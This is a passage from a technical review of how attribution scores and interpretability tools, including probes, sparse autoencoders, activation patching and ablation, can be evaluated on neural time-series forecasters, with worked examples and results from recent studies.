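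The tests also don't seem to cover the scores that Kechyn recommends. The tests rank individual positions, apparently by SHAP scores, whereas the recommended method scores groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions. It starts from a baseline window, reveals one group at a time, and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. The baseline forecast and these contributions add up exactly to the forecast, but each contribution depends on the order in which the groups are revealed. For the product x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, the input revealed second would get the whole output. Kechyn acknowledges this and uses one fixed order.

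Kechyn reveals a whole group of inputs at once because summing signed SHAP scores within a group can be misleading. For an item that is almost always on promotion, positive and negative scores can cancel, leaving the promotion group's total close to zero, as if the network ignored promotions. Revealing the group at once doesn't always solve this problem. In a linear forecaster, it gives the same total as summing the scores, so the two approaches can differ only when inputs interact. Reporting the sum of the absolute scores alongside the signed total would reveal the cancellation whether or not inputs interact.

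### Benchmarks on neural forecasters

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, compared 11 attribution methods on five forecasters, including DLinear, a transformer and a model adapted from a language model. The forecasters predicted 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the previous 96 hours. Islam and Fox measured how much the forecast changed when they masked the top-ranked 5% to 15% of inputs (comprehensiveness) and when they masked all the other inputs instead (sufficiency). A good ranking should produce a large change in the first test and a small one in the second.

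WinTSR, the paper's own method, had the best average rank on both datasets. It masks one input at a time and measures the absolute change in the forecast, then multiplies this by the absolute change from masking every variable at that time step. Feature ablation, which leaves out one input at a time, came second on both datasets. Integrated gradients came sixth on electricity and fourth on traffic. The two leading methods both score inputs by masking them and measuring how far the forecast moves. The benchmark grades attributions in nearly the same way, which may explain part of these methods' advantage.

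The two measures can also rank the same method differently. For the transformer on electricity data, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness of all the methods (16.1, compared with 12.7 for WinTSR) but the worst sufficiency (24.8, compared with 14.5 for WinTSR).

Older experiments by Ismail and colleagues give another reason not to rely on deletion alone. They replaced classifiers' inputs, in order of attribution score, with draws from the original distribution, which keeps the altered examples realistic. In most cases, the attribution methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy were the worst at identifying the planted signal.

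*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) tested MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, on four datasets by replacing the top-ranked lags with average values. A forecast step passed if this changed the forecast by at least a set proportion, and by clearly more than removing random or low-ranked lags did. The table shows the percentage of steps that passed.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, internal changes only | NVExplain, with simplified local model |
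|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

Integrated gradients and TimeSHAP did far better than random on all four datasets, but neither consistently beat the other. Attention weights did no better than random on two of the four.

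NVExplain's own scores are harder to interpret. Each score is a running total, over successive lags, of how much the network's internal summary of the window changes when the window moves forward one step. Each change is a distance and can't be negative, so the total never falls as more lags are included. The formula in the paper therefore ranks the lags by age, whatever the window or the forecaster. Read literally, it puts the oldest lags first, but the paper's chart shows the highest scores at recent lags, so the program may count in the opposite direction.

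If the most recent lags always score highest, the test removes those lags each time, and the high pass rates show mainly that recent values matter to MOMENT. Li and colleagues did not include a fixed ranking by recency, which would have been an informative comparison. Their scores are never negative, so the results cannot show whether an attribution has the correct sign.

### When opposite signs cancel

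Removing several inputs together can make a good ranking look bad. Suppose four inputs of a linear forecaster have attributions of +6, −6, +1 and +1. Removing the first two leaves the forecast unchanged, while removing the last two changes it by 2. A test that removes the two top-ranked inputs and measures the change in the forecast would therefore give a higher score to a method that ranks the last two highest than to one that correctly ranks the first two highest.

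Jang and colleagues identified this problem in earlier work on time-series classifiers. They proposed a measure called cumulative prediction difference, which removes inputs one at a time, from the largest absolute score down, and adds up the absolute changes in the output:

CPD = |f(x₀) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(x_{K−1}) − f(x_K)|

Here x₀ is the original window and x_k is the window after k removals. For a classifier, each term sums the changes in all the class probabilities. In the example with four inputs, the good ranking now scores 6 + 6 = 12 and the bad one scores 1 + 1 = 2.

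The main test used hospital records to predict whether patients would die. Because this is classification rather than forecasting, the results may not carry over to a network that outputs a number. The table compares the usual measure with the cumulative one. Extrmask and ContraLSP are methods that learn which inputs can be masked.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of inputs together (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
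|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |

By the usual measure, ranking inputs with positive scores first works best, because removing inputs that all push the output in the same direction has a large combined effect. By the cumulative measure, ranking by absolute score works better, and TIMING comes first. Its lead over ordinary integrated gradients is small here relative to the standard error, which is 0.021 for both methods. The lead was much larger on data from a boiler, where TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients scored 0.752.

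Jang and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked inputs first, which should hardly change the output. Extrmask and ContraLSP did poorly on this test. They tended to assign zero to inputs that lowered the predicted probability, even though removing those inputs changed the prediction.

The cumulative measure solves the cancellation problem but doesn't test the signs themselves. It ranks inputs by absolute score and adds absolute changes, so reversing the sign of every score would leave the result the same. Jang and colleagues also warn that deliberately alternating between positive and negative scores in the ranking can inflate the measure. A classifier's probability flattens near 0 and 1, so alternating removals can keep it in the middle range, where it changes most. Alternating would not inflate the measure for a linear forecaster, because the total is the sum of the removed inputs' absolute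 attributions in any order.

Tests that use planted signals and tests that use cumulative removal can also favour different methods. On the artificial dataset Switch-Feature, ContraLSP recovered more of the planted signal than TIMING (recall of 0.851 versus 0.434), but TIMING had the higher cumulative difference (0.208 versus 0.158). A plausible reason is that the network did not use the whole planted signal. If so, TIMING described the network better even though ContraLSP described the data better.

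### Redundant inputs and signs that concern error

Zhao and colleagues used deletion to test whether TempShap handles inputs that duplicate each other. They generated two noisy copies of the same signal and measured their joint value, the increase in squared error from removing both. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap's scores for the pair added up to 104% of the joint value on average, while the leave-one-out scores added up to 50%.

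A small example gives almost the same figures. Suppose the outcome is 1, both inputs are 1, their baselines are 0, and the forecast is the average of the two inputs. The squared error is 0 with both inputs, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Leaving out either input raises the error by 0.25, so the two scores add up to 0.5, half of the joint value of 1. Starting from the baselines, restoring one input reduces the error by 0.75, and restoring the other then reduces it by 0.25. The Shapley value averages these reductions over the two possible orders, so each input gets 0.5 and the two scores add up to the full joint value.

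In this example, the shortfall comes from squaring the error. If the scores measure changes in the forecast instead, leaving out either input changes it by 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the change from leaving out both. So redundant inputs alone don't make leave-one-out scores too small for a linear forecaster. They can for a nonlinear one, such as one that returns the larger of two equal inputs.

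Shapley values can credit the pair with much more than 104% of its joint value. When Zhao and colleagues treated each variable's whole history as one input instead of scoring cells separately, the exact Shapley values credited the pair with 347%. This is possible because completeness fixes the total credit over all inputs but not the share that any two of them receive. When the correlation between the copies was 0.20, TempShap credited the pair with 72% and leave-one-out credited it with 84%, but the results varied too much between runs to separate the two methods.

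They then tested rankings on the nine real forecasters, training each three times. They computed the scores on 24 windows, averaged them into a ranking, and deleted inputs in ranked order from 24 other windows. Their measure gives more weight to accuracy lost early in the deletion. When they replaced each deleted input with its mean, TempShap's signed ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs and PAX-TS in 24. Ranking by TempShap's absolute scores beat PAX-TS in only 14.

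The signs help because the signed ranking first deletes the inputs that made forecasts more accurate. The inputs that made forecasts less accurate remain, and the forecasts can become worse than with no inputs at all. This is evidence that the signs carry over to new windows. But the signs describe effects on error, so the test can't support a claim that recent values push the forecast down.

The advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced the removed inputs with estimates based on the remaining inputs instead of with the mean. These estimates keep the altered windows closer to real ones. The table shows the median scores, where a higher score means an earlier loss of accuracy.

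| Ranking | Deleted inputs replaced with their mean | Deleted inputs estimated from the others |
|---|---|---|
| TempShap, signed | 0.931 | 0.097 |
| TempShap, absolute | 0.901 | 0.269 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 |
| Leave one out | 0.892 | 0.216 |

When estimated values replaced the deleted inputs, the signed ranking beat PAX-TS in only 3 of 27 runs and leave-one-out in 11. The estimates were sometimes poor on the oil-temperature data, but excluding those runs did not restore the signed ranking's advantage. Zhao and colleagues have no explanation yet. Neighbouring hours may let the estimate recover much of what the deletion removed, so deleting the most useful inputs first would then do less damage. The best ranking depends on how the test replaces deleted inputs, so a deletion result means little unless the researcher reports the replacement rule.

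### Testing the signs directly

A more direct test is to change one input slightly and compare whether the forecast rises or falls with the sign of the input's score. The comparison has to account for the baseline, because an input below its baseline can correctly have a negative score even though raising it raises the forecast, as with the last value of 90 in the low-demand example.

An analyst can avoid this problem by moving each input a small step towards its baseline. This should undo part of the input's contribution, so the forecast should fall if the score is positive and rise if it is negative. In the example, moving the last value from 90 to 91 raises the forecast, as expected from its negative score. Equivalently, the analyst can divide each score by the input minus its baseline and compare the sign of the result with the effect of a small increase in the input. The analyst repeats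 the test for every lag in many windows and reports how often the directions agree. Random signs would agree about half the time, and exact scores for a linear forecaster would always agree.

The test shows whether the scores describe effects near the actual window, as they must for the caption "Raising the last value lowers the forecast" to be correct. Changing the input by steps of several sizes would show how far from the window the answer holds. If the forecaster is nonlinear, disagreement doesn't prove that the attribution method is wrong, because the direction of the effect can change between the baseline and the actual window.

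A related measure, infidelity, compares the predicted and actual sizes of the change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula, which Yeh and colleagues introduced:

infidelity = average of [Σ aᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is a random change to the inputs and aᵢ is the score of input i. A score with the wrong sign or the wrong size increases the infidelity, so infidelity can't be used to count the wrong signs. The formula also treats each score as a rate of change. For the two-lag forecaster with weights of 1.5 and −0.6, the contributions are 6 and −1.2. If the first contribution were a rate of change, lowering lag 1 by 1 would reduce the forecast by 6, but the forecast falls by only 1.5. Dividing the contributions by the lags' distances from the baseline, 4 and 2, recovers the weights and brings the infidelity to zero.

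In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) measured the infidelity of attributions for time-series classifiers. The worst method's average infidelity was only about 7% higher than the best method's, and no method came first in all their tests.

The closest work on forecasters, *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026), begins with the function f = x₁ − x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give both inputs a score of +1. The second input's score is positive because the input is below its baseline and has a negative weight. Someone who read the scores as the direction to move the inputs to increase the output would raise both by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged.

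Hui and colleagues then trained networks on simulated ocean data and scored several explanation methods. One of their measures shifts all the inputs together along the pattern in the explanation and records how strongly the forecast responds. It ignores the direction of the response, so reversing every sign in the pattern would not change the score. Another measure, which does account for direction, keeps only the part of the input that matches the pattern and checks whether this reproduces the difference between the original forecast and the forecast for an average state. Their own method, which combines gradients from many training examples, scored highest on this second measure.

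They also changed the simulated ocean. Shifting it toward the pattern for an extreme event generally produced a strong El Niño or La Niña ten months later, and shifting it the opposite way could prevent one. This is unusually direct evidence that the signs in an explanation can be correct for the system as well as the network, although the system here was a simulation. But the experiment tested whole maps of ocean conditions rather than each input's score, and the inputs were not a sequence of lags.

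Bilodeau and colleagues came closer to testing the signs of individual attributions, but they used tabular and image models. No published study appears to have run the test lag by lag on a neural forecaster. For the 24-hour electricity window, the test would take only 24 extra runs per forecast.

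## What attributions leave open about the network's internal computation

Even if the scores in the electricity chart passed every test in the previous section, they would only describe how the forecast responds to its inputs. The caption "The network subtracts recent values" is a claim about how the network computes the forecast from those inputs, and networks that compute it differently can have exactly the same scores.

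### One response function, three networks

Shapley values use no information about a network except its outputs on altered windows. Integrated gradients may seem to go deeper, because software computes gradients by working backwards through the layers. But if an input x affects the forecast through an internal quantity h, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂x = ∂f/∂x

and the right-hand side does not contain h. The layers determine how the software arrives at the gradient but not its value.

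Integrated gradients are implementation invariant, meaning that they give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every method that adds up gradients along a fixed path from the baseline to the input has this property. Shapley values have it too. Since different networks can compute the same function, these scores can't show which of those networks made the forecast.

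The slope-extending forecaster 2y₁ − y₂ is a simple example. Suppose demand falls from 101 to 97 and the baseline is 100 for both hours. The table shows three networks that compute this forecast, two of which have a unit d for the latest change.

| Network | Internal steps | Forecast | Scores of lags 1 and 2 | Forecast with d set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2y₁ − y₂ in one step | 93 | −6, −1 | has no d |
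| Last value plus change | d = y₁ − y₂, then y₁ + d | 93 | −6, −1 | 97 |
| Average plus change | d = y₁ − y₂ and m = (y₁ + y₂)/2, then m + 1.5d | 93 | −6, −1 | 99 |

The statement "the network calculates the latest change in demand" is false for the direct network and true for the other two, but the three networks cannot be distinguished by their forecasts or scores. NLinear could compute the same forecast by subtracting the last value from the one before it, multiplying the result by −1 and adding the last value back. It would then be literally true that the network subtracts the last value, even though that value (lag 1) has a weight of +2 in the forecast and raising it raises the forecast.

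Every trained network has counterparts with different weights that produce exactly the same forecasts, even though two separately trained networks almost never agree on every window. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its constant, and halving the weights out of it leaves every forecast unchanged. The rescaled network computes its forecasts in much the same way, but a network with linear steps also has counterparts whose internal computations differ as much as those in the table. If two networks' forecasts do differ, a difference in their attribution scores reflects their different responses and still does not identify the steps inside them.

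Sundararajan and colleagues consider invariance a requirement for a good method. Depending on the random start, training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they don't want the scores to depend on which weights it produces. This requirement makes sense if the purpose is to divide a forecast among its inputs. They acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

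### What the scores can rule out

The scores still provide some evidence about the internal computation, because any proposed computation implies a response function that the scores can contradict. For example, if a network only repeats the last value, its integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values must be zero at every lag except lag 1. A nonzero value at lag 2 would rule out that explanation. A nonzero conditional Shapley value would not, because this method can credit inputs that the network doesn't use.

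Comparing scores across windows can rule out more mechanisms. If a network processed each lag separately and added the results, the score at lag 1 would depend only on that lag's value and baseline. Suppose lag 1 has the same value, 97, and the same baseline in two windows, but its score is −6 in one and +2 in the other. Then the network must combine lag 1 with other lags nonlinearly, though we can't tell from the scores where or how.

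An input with a score of zero can still affect the output, because its positive and negative effects can cancel between the baseline and the actual value. Zeros can also come from the attribution method. For example, guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on their way back through ReLU units, so it can give a score of zero to an input that lowers the output.

The architecture also affects how much attributions leave open. If the forecaster is a single linear layer applied to raw values, its response function determines its weights, and therefore its entire computation. Each further layer allows more internal computations that produce the same responses. Attributions can therefore refute a claim about the internal computation, but to confirm one, the analyst must rule out every alternative with the same response function.

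### Scores that depend on the wiring

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that also passes scores backwards through the layers, are not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Network f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU, and network g subtracts it before. Their outputs could differ only when x₁ is below 1, but both return zero there, so they compute the same function. For inputs of 3 and 1, both return 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in either network. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the two networks subtract the 1 at different points.

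DeepLIFT scores therefore contain some information about the wiring, but an analyst who sees 2 and −1 can't separate it from information about the response function. DeepLIFT also misses many internal differences. It gives −6 and −1 for each of the three slope-extending networks because every step in them is linear. The same applies to DeepSHAP, which Naviglio and Lillo used on their stock-price network.

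### Tools for looking inside a network

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the network's hidden state (the values of its internal units). If a probe can recover the recent slope of demand, the hidden state contains that information, but the network may not use it. A linear probe trained on the two inputs of the direct network above would recover the latest change perfectly, although no unit in that network computes it.

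Ablation, as in the barometer example, tests whether the network depends on a part. The result can depend on what the researcher replaces the part's output with, such as zero or an average, as it does when the researcher deletes inputs.

In activation patching, a researcher records a unit's value while the network runs on one window and inserts it into a run on another. In the "last value plus change" network, d is −4 when demand falls from 101 to 97. When demand instead rises from 97 to 101, d is +4 and the forecast is 105. Inserting the stored −4 into this second run lowers the forecast to 97, which shows that the unit passes on the signed change in demand.

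A single unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers also look for more meaningful components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. They examine which inputs activate a feature, then remove or amplify it and measure the effect on the output. The sum never quite matches the original hidden state, and this error can distort the experiments.

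Attribution methods can also score internal units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes conductance, a version of integrated gradients that uses the same path from baseline to input but counts only the part of the gradient that flows through a chosen unit. In the "last value plus change" network, conductance splits lag 1's score of −6 into −3 through d and −3 through the direct connection, while all of lag 2's score of −1 passes through d. The direct network has no such split, so conductance can tell the two networks apart and ordinary integrated gradients cannot.

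In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use internal attributions to measure how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, then train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of units that act together. In an image classifier, they used the groups to choose channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern) important for recognising black widow spiders. Removing the top 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected the others.

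Melander and colleagues point out that a very active unit can lower the output, which a map of activity alone would not show. The sign of a contribution reflects the unit's net effect on the output, not the sign of its weights. Their method seems well suited to claims about suppression, but they tested it on image classifiers and retina models, not on forecasters. They also built their groups from positive contributions only, so an analyst looking for units that suppress the forecast would have to extend the method.

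### Sparse features in Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos, which has 24 encoder layers that process the window and 24 decoder layers that produce the forecast. Mishra placed autoencoders at six points in the model. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at once. In each of 392 experiments on electricity-transformer data, Mishra removed a single feature from one of three encoder layers and measured the change in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes.

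Every removal increased the error. The largest increase was 38.61, for a feature in block 11, near the middle of the encoder. The median increase in that block was only 1.26, so a few features mattered far more than the rest. When Mishra removed features from the same block cumulatively, the error rose from 2.61 to 25.32 after 64 removals. Removing the most important feature alone raised the error more than that, even though it was apparently among the 64. The effects of individual features are therefore not additive, and some of the estimates may be imprecise, since this experiment used only 256 windows with four sampled forecasts each.

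In the final encoder layer, block 23, removing any one of 64 features increased the error, but removing all of them cumulatively reduced it from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that some of these features help with other kinds of data but interfere on this dataset. However, in a larger run with 1,024 windows and 200 features, the error barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58, so the earlier improvement may have been noise.

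The larger run also casts doubt on the single-feature results for that layer. Each of the 200 removals increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, but 200 different features are unlikely to be equally important. Mishra compared each altered run with the original model, so the increase includes any error from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the hidden state. That shared error probably accounts for nearly all of the 2.37. It can't explain the wide spread in block 11, so the evidence that particular features matter is better there.

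*TSAE*, which trains sparse autoencoders on PatchTST, avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts from the reconstructed hidden state with and without the feature, so both include the reconstruction error. As a further control, it subtracts the feature directly from the original hidden state. On three datasets, reconstruction with its sparse autoencoder caused 4.3% to 26.4% less forecast error than with the best of four alternatives.

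Mishra labelled features by how closely their activity followed known patterns in artificial series, such as trends and sudden shifts in level. Block 11 had 1,024 features for upward level shifts and only 45 for seasonality, and Mishra concluded that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. But 83% of features were unlabelled, and counting labels does not show which kinds of feature most influence the forecasts. Mishra also measured the effect of removing features by the error, which doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the forecast.

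### Removing whole layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. A layer contains several attention heads, each of which combines information from different positions in its own way, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed these parts from five pretrained forecasters. They found that removing entire middle layers did little harm to any of the five, while the first and last layers mattered most.

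The table shows how the mean absolute scaled error of three of the forecasters changed on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 144,000 test series.

| Forecaster | Attention heads removed | Feed-forward blocks removed | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.12% |
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.54% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | 8.54% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.10% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.24% |
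| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.71% |

A difference in method could explain why these results seem to conflict with Mishra's finding that the middle of the encoder is critical. Bao and colleagues removed only what a layer adds to the residual stream, while Mishra altered the whole stream at that point, including everything earlier layers had added. For example, an important feature in block 11 could have come from block 3. Removing block 11's own addition would then do little damage, while removing the feature would do a lot.

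A small effect from ablating part of a network doesn't prove that the part was unused. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which later attention heads compensated for the loss of earlier ones. If forecasters compensate in the same way, ablation will underestimate how much a part normally contributes.

Pretrained forecasters often copy a stretch of the window into the forecast, which Bao and colleagues call context parroting. In Chronos, some attention heads concentrate on a few past positions and others spread their attention widely. Removing a single concentrated head could break the copying, while removing the diffuse heads did not. This is among the better evidence for an internal mechanism in a forecaster, because removing an identified part changes a specific behaviour.

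### Features with little effect in a small transformer

Yıldırım studied a much smaller forecaster, a single-layer PatchTST, on eight datasets and four horizons. Language models seem to represent more features in a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition. If PatchTST did this too, a larger autoencoder dictionary should recover more of those features and preserve the forecasts better.

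Yıldırım replaced the feed-forward block's internal values with reconstructions from dictionaries half as large and four times as large as the block. This eightfold increase in dictionary size changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by about 0.031 of each series' standard deviation on average and 0.061 at most. Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasting on these benchmarks does not require superposition.

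Setting all of the block's values to zero did increase the error in 28 of 32 cases, with a median increase of 6.8% and a maximum of 131.4%. The block's contribution may therefore be spread over many features that each matter little alone. Yıldırım may also have picked the wrong features, since the most active ones need not contribute the most, as Melander and colleagues found in image classifiers. Yıldırım also says that training the autoencoder differently might recover stronger features.

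### Probes and the forecast's actual response

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether information in the hidden state affects the forecast. They generated artificial series from known laws, such as a linear trend, an oscillation or a return to the mean. They then used probes to try to recover each law's parameter, like the slope of the trend, from the hidden states of nine pretrained forecasters.

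The test of the forecast's response used pairs of windows with the same noise but different values of one parameter. It compared the change in the forecast with the change expected from the law. A response of 1 matches that of a reference forecaster that knows the law, 0 means no matching change, and a negative value means a change in the opposite direction.

The main comparison covers seven laws and nine models, or 63 combinations. In 42 of them, the probe score was above 0.95, where 1 is as good as a reference estimate made with knowledge of the law. But the median forecast response was only 0.46. The table gives four models' results for the slope of a linear trend.

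| Model | Probe's recovery of the slope | Forecast's response to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |

A probe recovers the slope of the history almost perfectly from Timer-XL's hidden state, but when that slope increases, the slope of the model's forecast tends to fall. Time-MoE and TTM-R2 show the same reversal. An analyst who relied on the probes would probably expect all three models to continue a trend. TimesFM 3's forecasts respond correctly to the slope, but the probe recovers it poorly, and a more flexible probe did no better. Perhaps the network represents the slope outside the states that the probe examined.

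Yang and colleagues next asked whether the hidden states could support the right response. For each window, they calculated a small change to the hidden state that should move the forecast as the law requires. This change worked in all 63 combinations, with a median response of 1.00. But when they changed the parameter in the input instead, the hidden state moved in an almost unrelated direction, with a median cosine of 0.028 between the two directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

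Yang and colleagues state explicitly that successfully steering a forecast by editing the hidden state doesn't show that the network normally uses that route. They also tested edits aimed at the wrong response, taken from other series. In 51 of 63 combinations, summarising these edits took the same number of directions as summarising the edits aimed at the right response, so a compact set of effective directions is weak evidence that the network is organised around the parameter.

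The forecast's response also varied with the data. When Yang and colleagues added a trend to real electricity-transformer readings, the models' overall response was negative, between −1.40 and −0.62 depending on the trend's strength. With the strongest trend, the response was +0.89 on electricity consumption and +0.71 on weather data. Changing the input tests a forecast's behavior more directly than a probe does, but the result may hold only for similar windows.

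A smaller project on ODEFormer also shows how little a successful probe can establish. ODEFormer is a transformer with 86 million parameters that receives points on a curve and returns a differential equation that could have produced them. The researchers suspected that it first estimates the curve's slope at each point. On S-shaped curves, one attention head concentrated on the steep part. Probes could predict when the slope was greatest but were poor at predicting how steep the curve was there.

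A network that calculates slopes would probably represent their size as well as the time of the peak. But a network could also locate the steep part without calculating slopes, for example by finding where the curve is halfway between its two flat ends. The team considers its evidence preliminary and notes that a lack of training data, or a more complicated way of storing the size, could explain the probe's failure. It also tried SHAP early in the project but did not find it fruitful.

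### Patching a time-series classifier

Kalnāre and colleagues demonstrate activation patching on a transformer that identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing Japanese vowels in a recording. The network has three layers with eight attention heads each and classifies 97.57% of the test recordings correctly. They chose two recordings of the same speaker, one for which the network gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 and one for which it gave only 0.11.

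Copying the outputs of all first-layer heads from the good run into the bad one raised the probability of the correct speaker by 0.89, to almost 1. Copying head 6's output alone raised it by 0.68. When Kalnāre and colleagues copied that output one time step at a time, the separate effects added up to 0.43, and two of them were slightly negative. The steps work partly in combination, so a chart of single-step effects would understate the head's effect.

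Combining five of the most effective single patches raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.54, but adding a sixth, which had helped on its own, reduced it to 0.48. The effect of patching one part of the network can therefore depend on which other parts are already patched, just as an input's contribution can depend on the other inputs.

In a second pair of recordings, patching the first layer again had the largest effect, and patching all its heads raised the probability by 0.67. But the most effective head was head 3, which raised it by about 0.19. Two pairs are too few to show which heads the network generally relies on. For a forecaster, the researcher would measure the change in the forecast instead of a class probability and need to repeat the test over many pairs of windows.

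### Findings that need a control

Sparse autoencoders can find features that seem interpretable even in a network that has learned nothing. Yıldırım cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who extracted such features from transformers with random, untrained weights. These features may only reflect patterns in the data. A feature labeled "seasonality" is therefore better evidence of learned computation if the same procedure finds far fewer such features in an untrained copy of the forecaster.

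Probe results need a similar check against the raw input. Yang and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the slope of a trend about as well from the original series as from the hidden states, so the network may just have passed this information along. For mean reversion, linear probes on the raw series did no better than chance, but probes on the hidden states came close to the reference. The models must have transformed the input in a way that let a linear probe recover that parameter, although the forecasts may not use it.

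To test the caption's claim about subtraction, the analyst could use conductance or patching to find the units to ablate. If ablating them had no effect, but other units might be compensating, the claim would remain undecided.

### Input scores and a verified mechanism in the same forecaster

No published study appears to have compared input attributions with an independently verified internal mechanism in the same forecaster. NVExplain comes close because it scores lags by changes in the forecaster's hidden state. However, Li and colleagues tested those scores only by replacing lags, and the scores don't establish which internal parts produce the forecast.

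The evaluation protocol in *TSAE* compares hidden features with saliency and occlusion, two methods that score inputs. This tests whether the features provide information beyond the input scores, not whether the scores agree with a known mechanism. The work on SHAP and causal effects inside language models compared attributions with interventions, but it scored internal features, not past values in a forecaster.

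The copying heads in Chronos would be a good place to start. A researcher could compute input scores for a forecast that copies an earlier stretch of the window, then remove the head that does the copying and compute them again. If the head carries that stretch into the forecast, the scores for that stretch should shrink. In the simpler "last value plus change" network, setting d to zero changes the scores of lags 1 and 2 from −6 and −1 to −3 and 0, and the difference is the part of each score that depended on d.

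Such experiments could also test how much the invariance argument matters in practice. The argument proves that different computations can produce the same scores, but leaves open how often training produces each one. If forecasters that respond to recent values in a certain way nearly always used the same internal steps, their scores would be a useful clue to those steps. To find out, researchers would need to examine the internals of many trained forecasters with similar scores.
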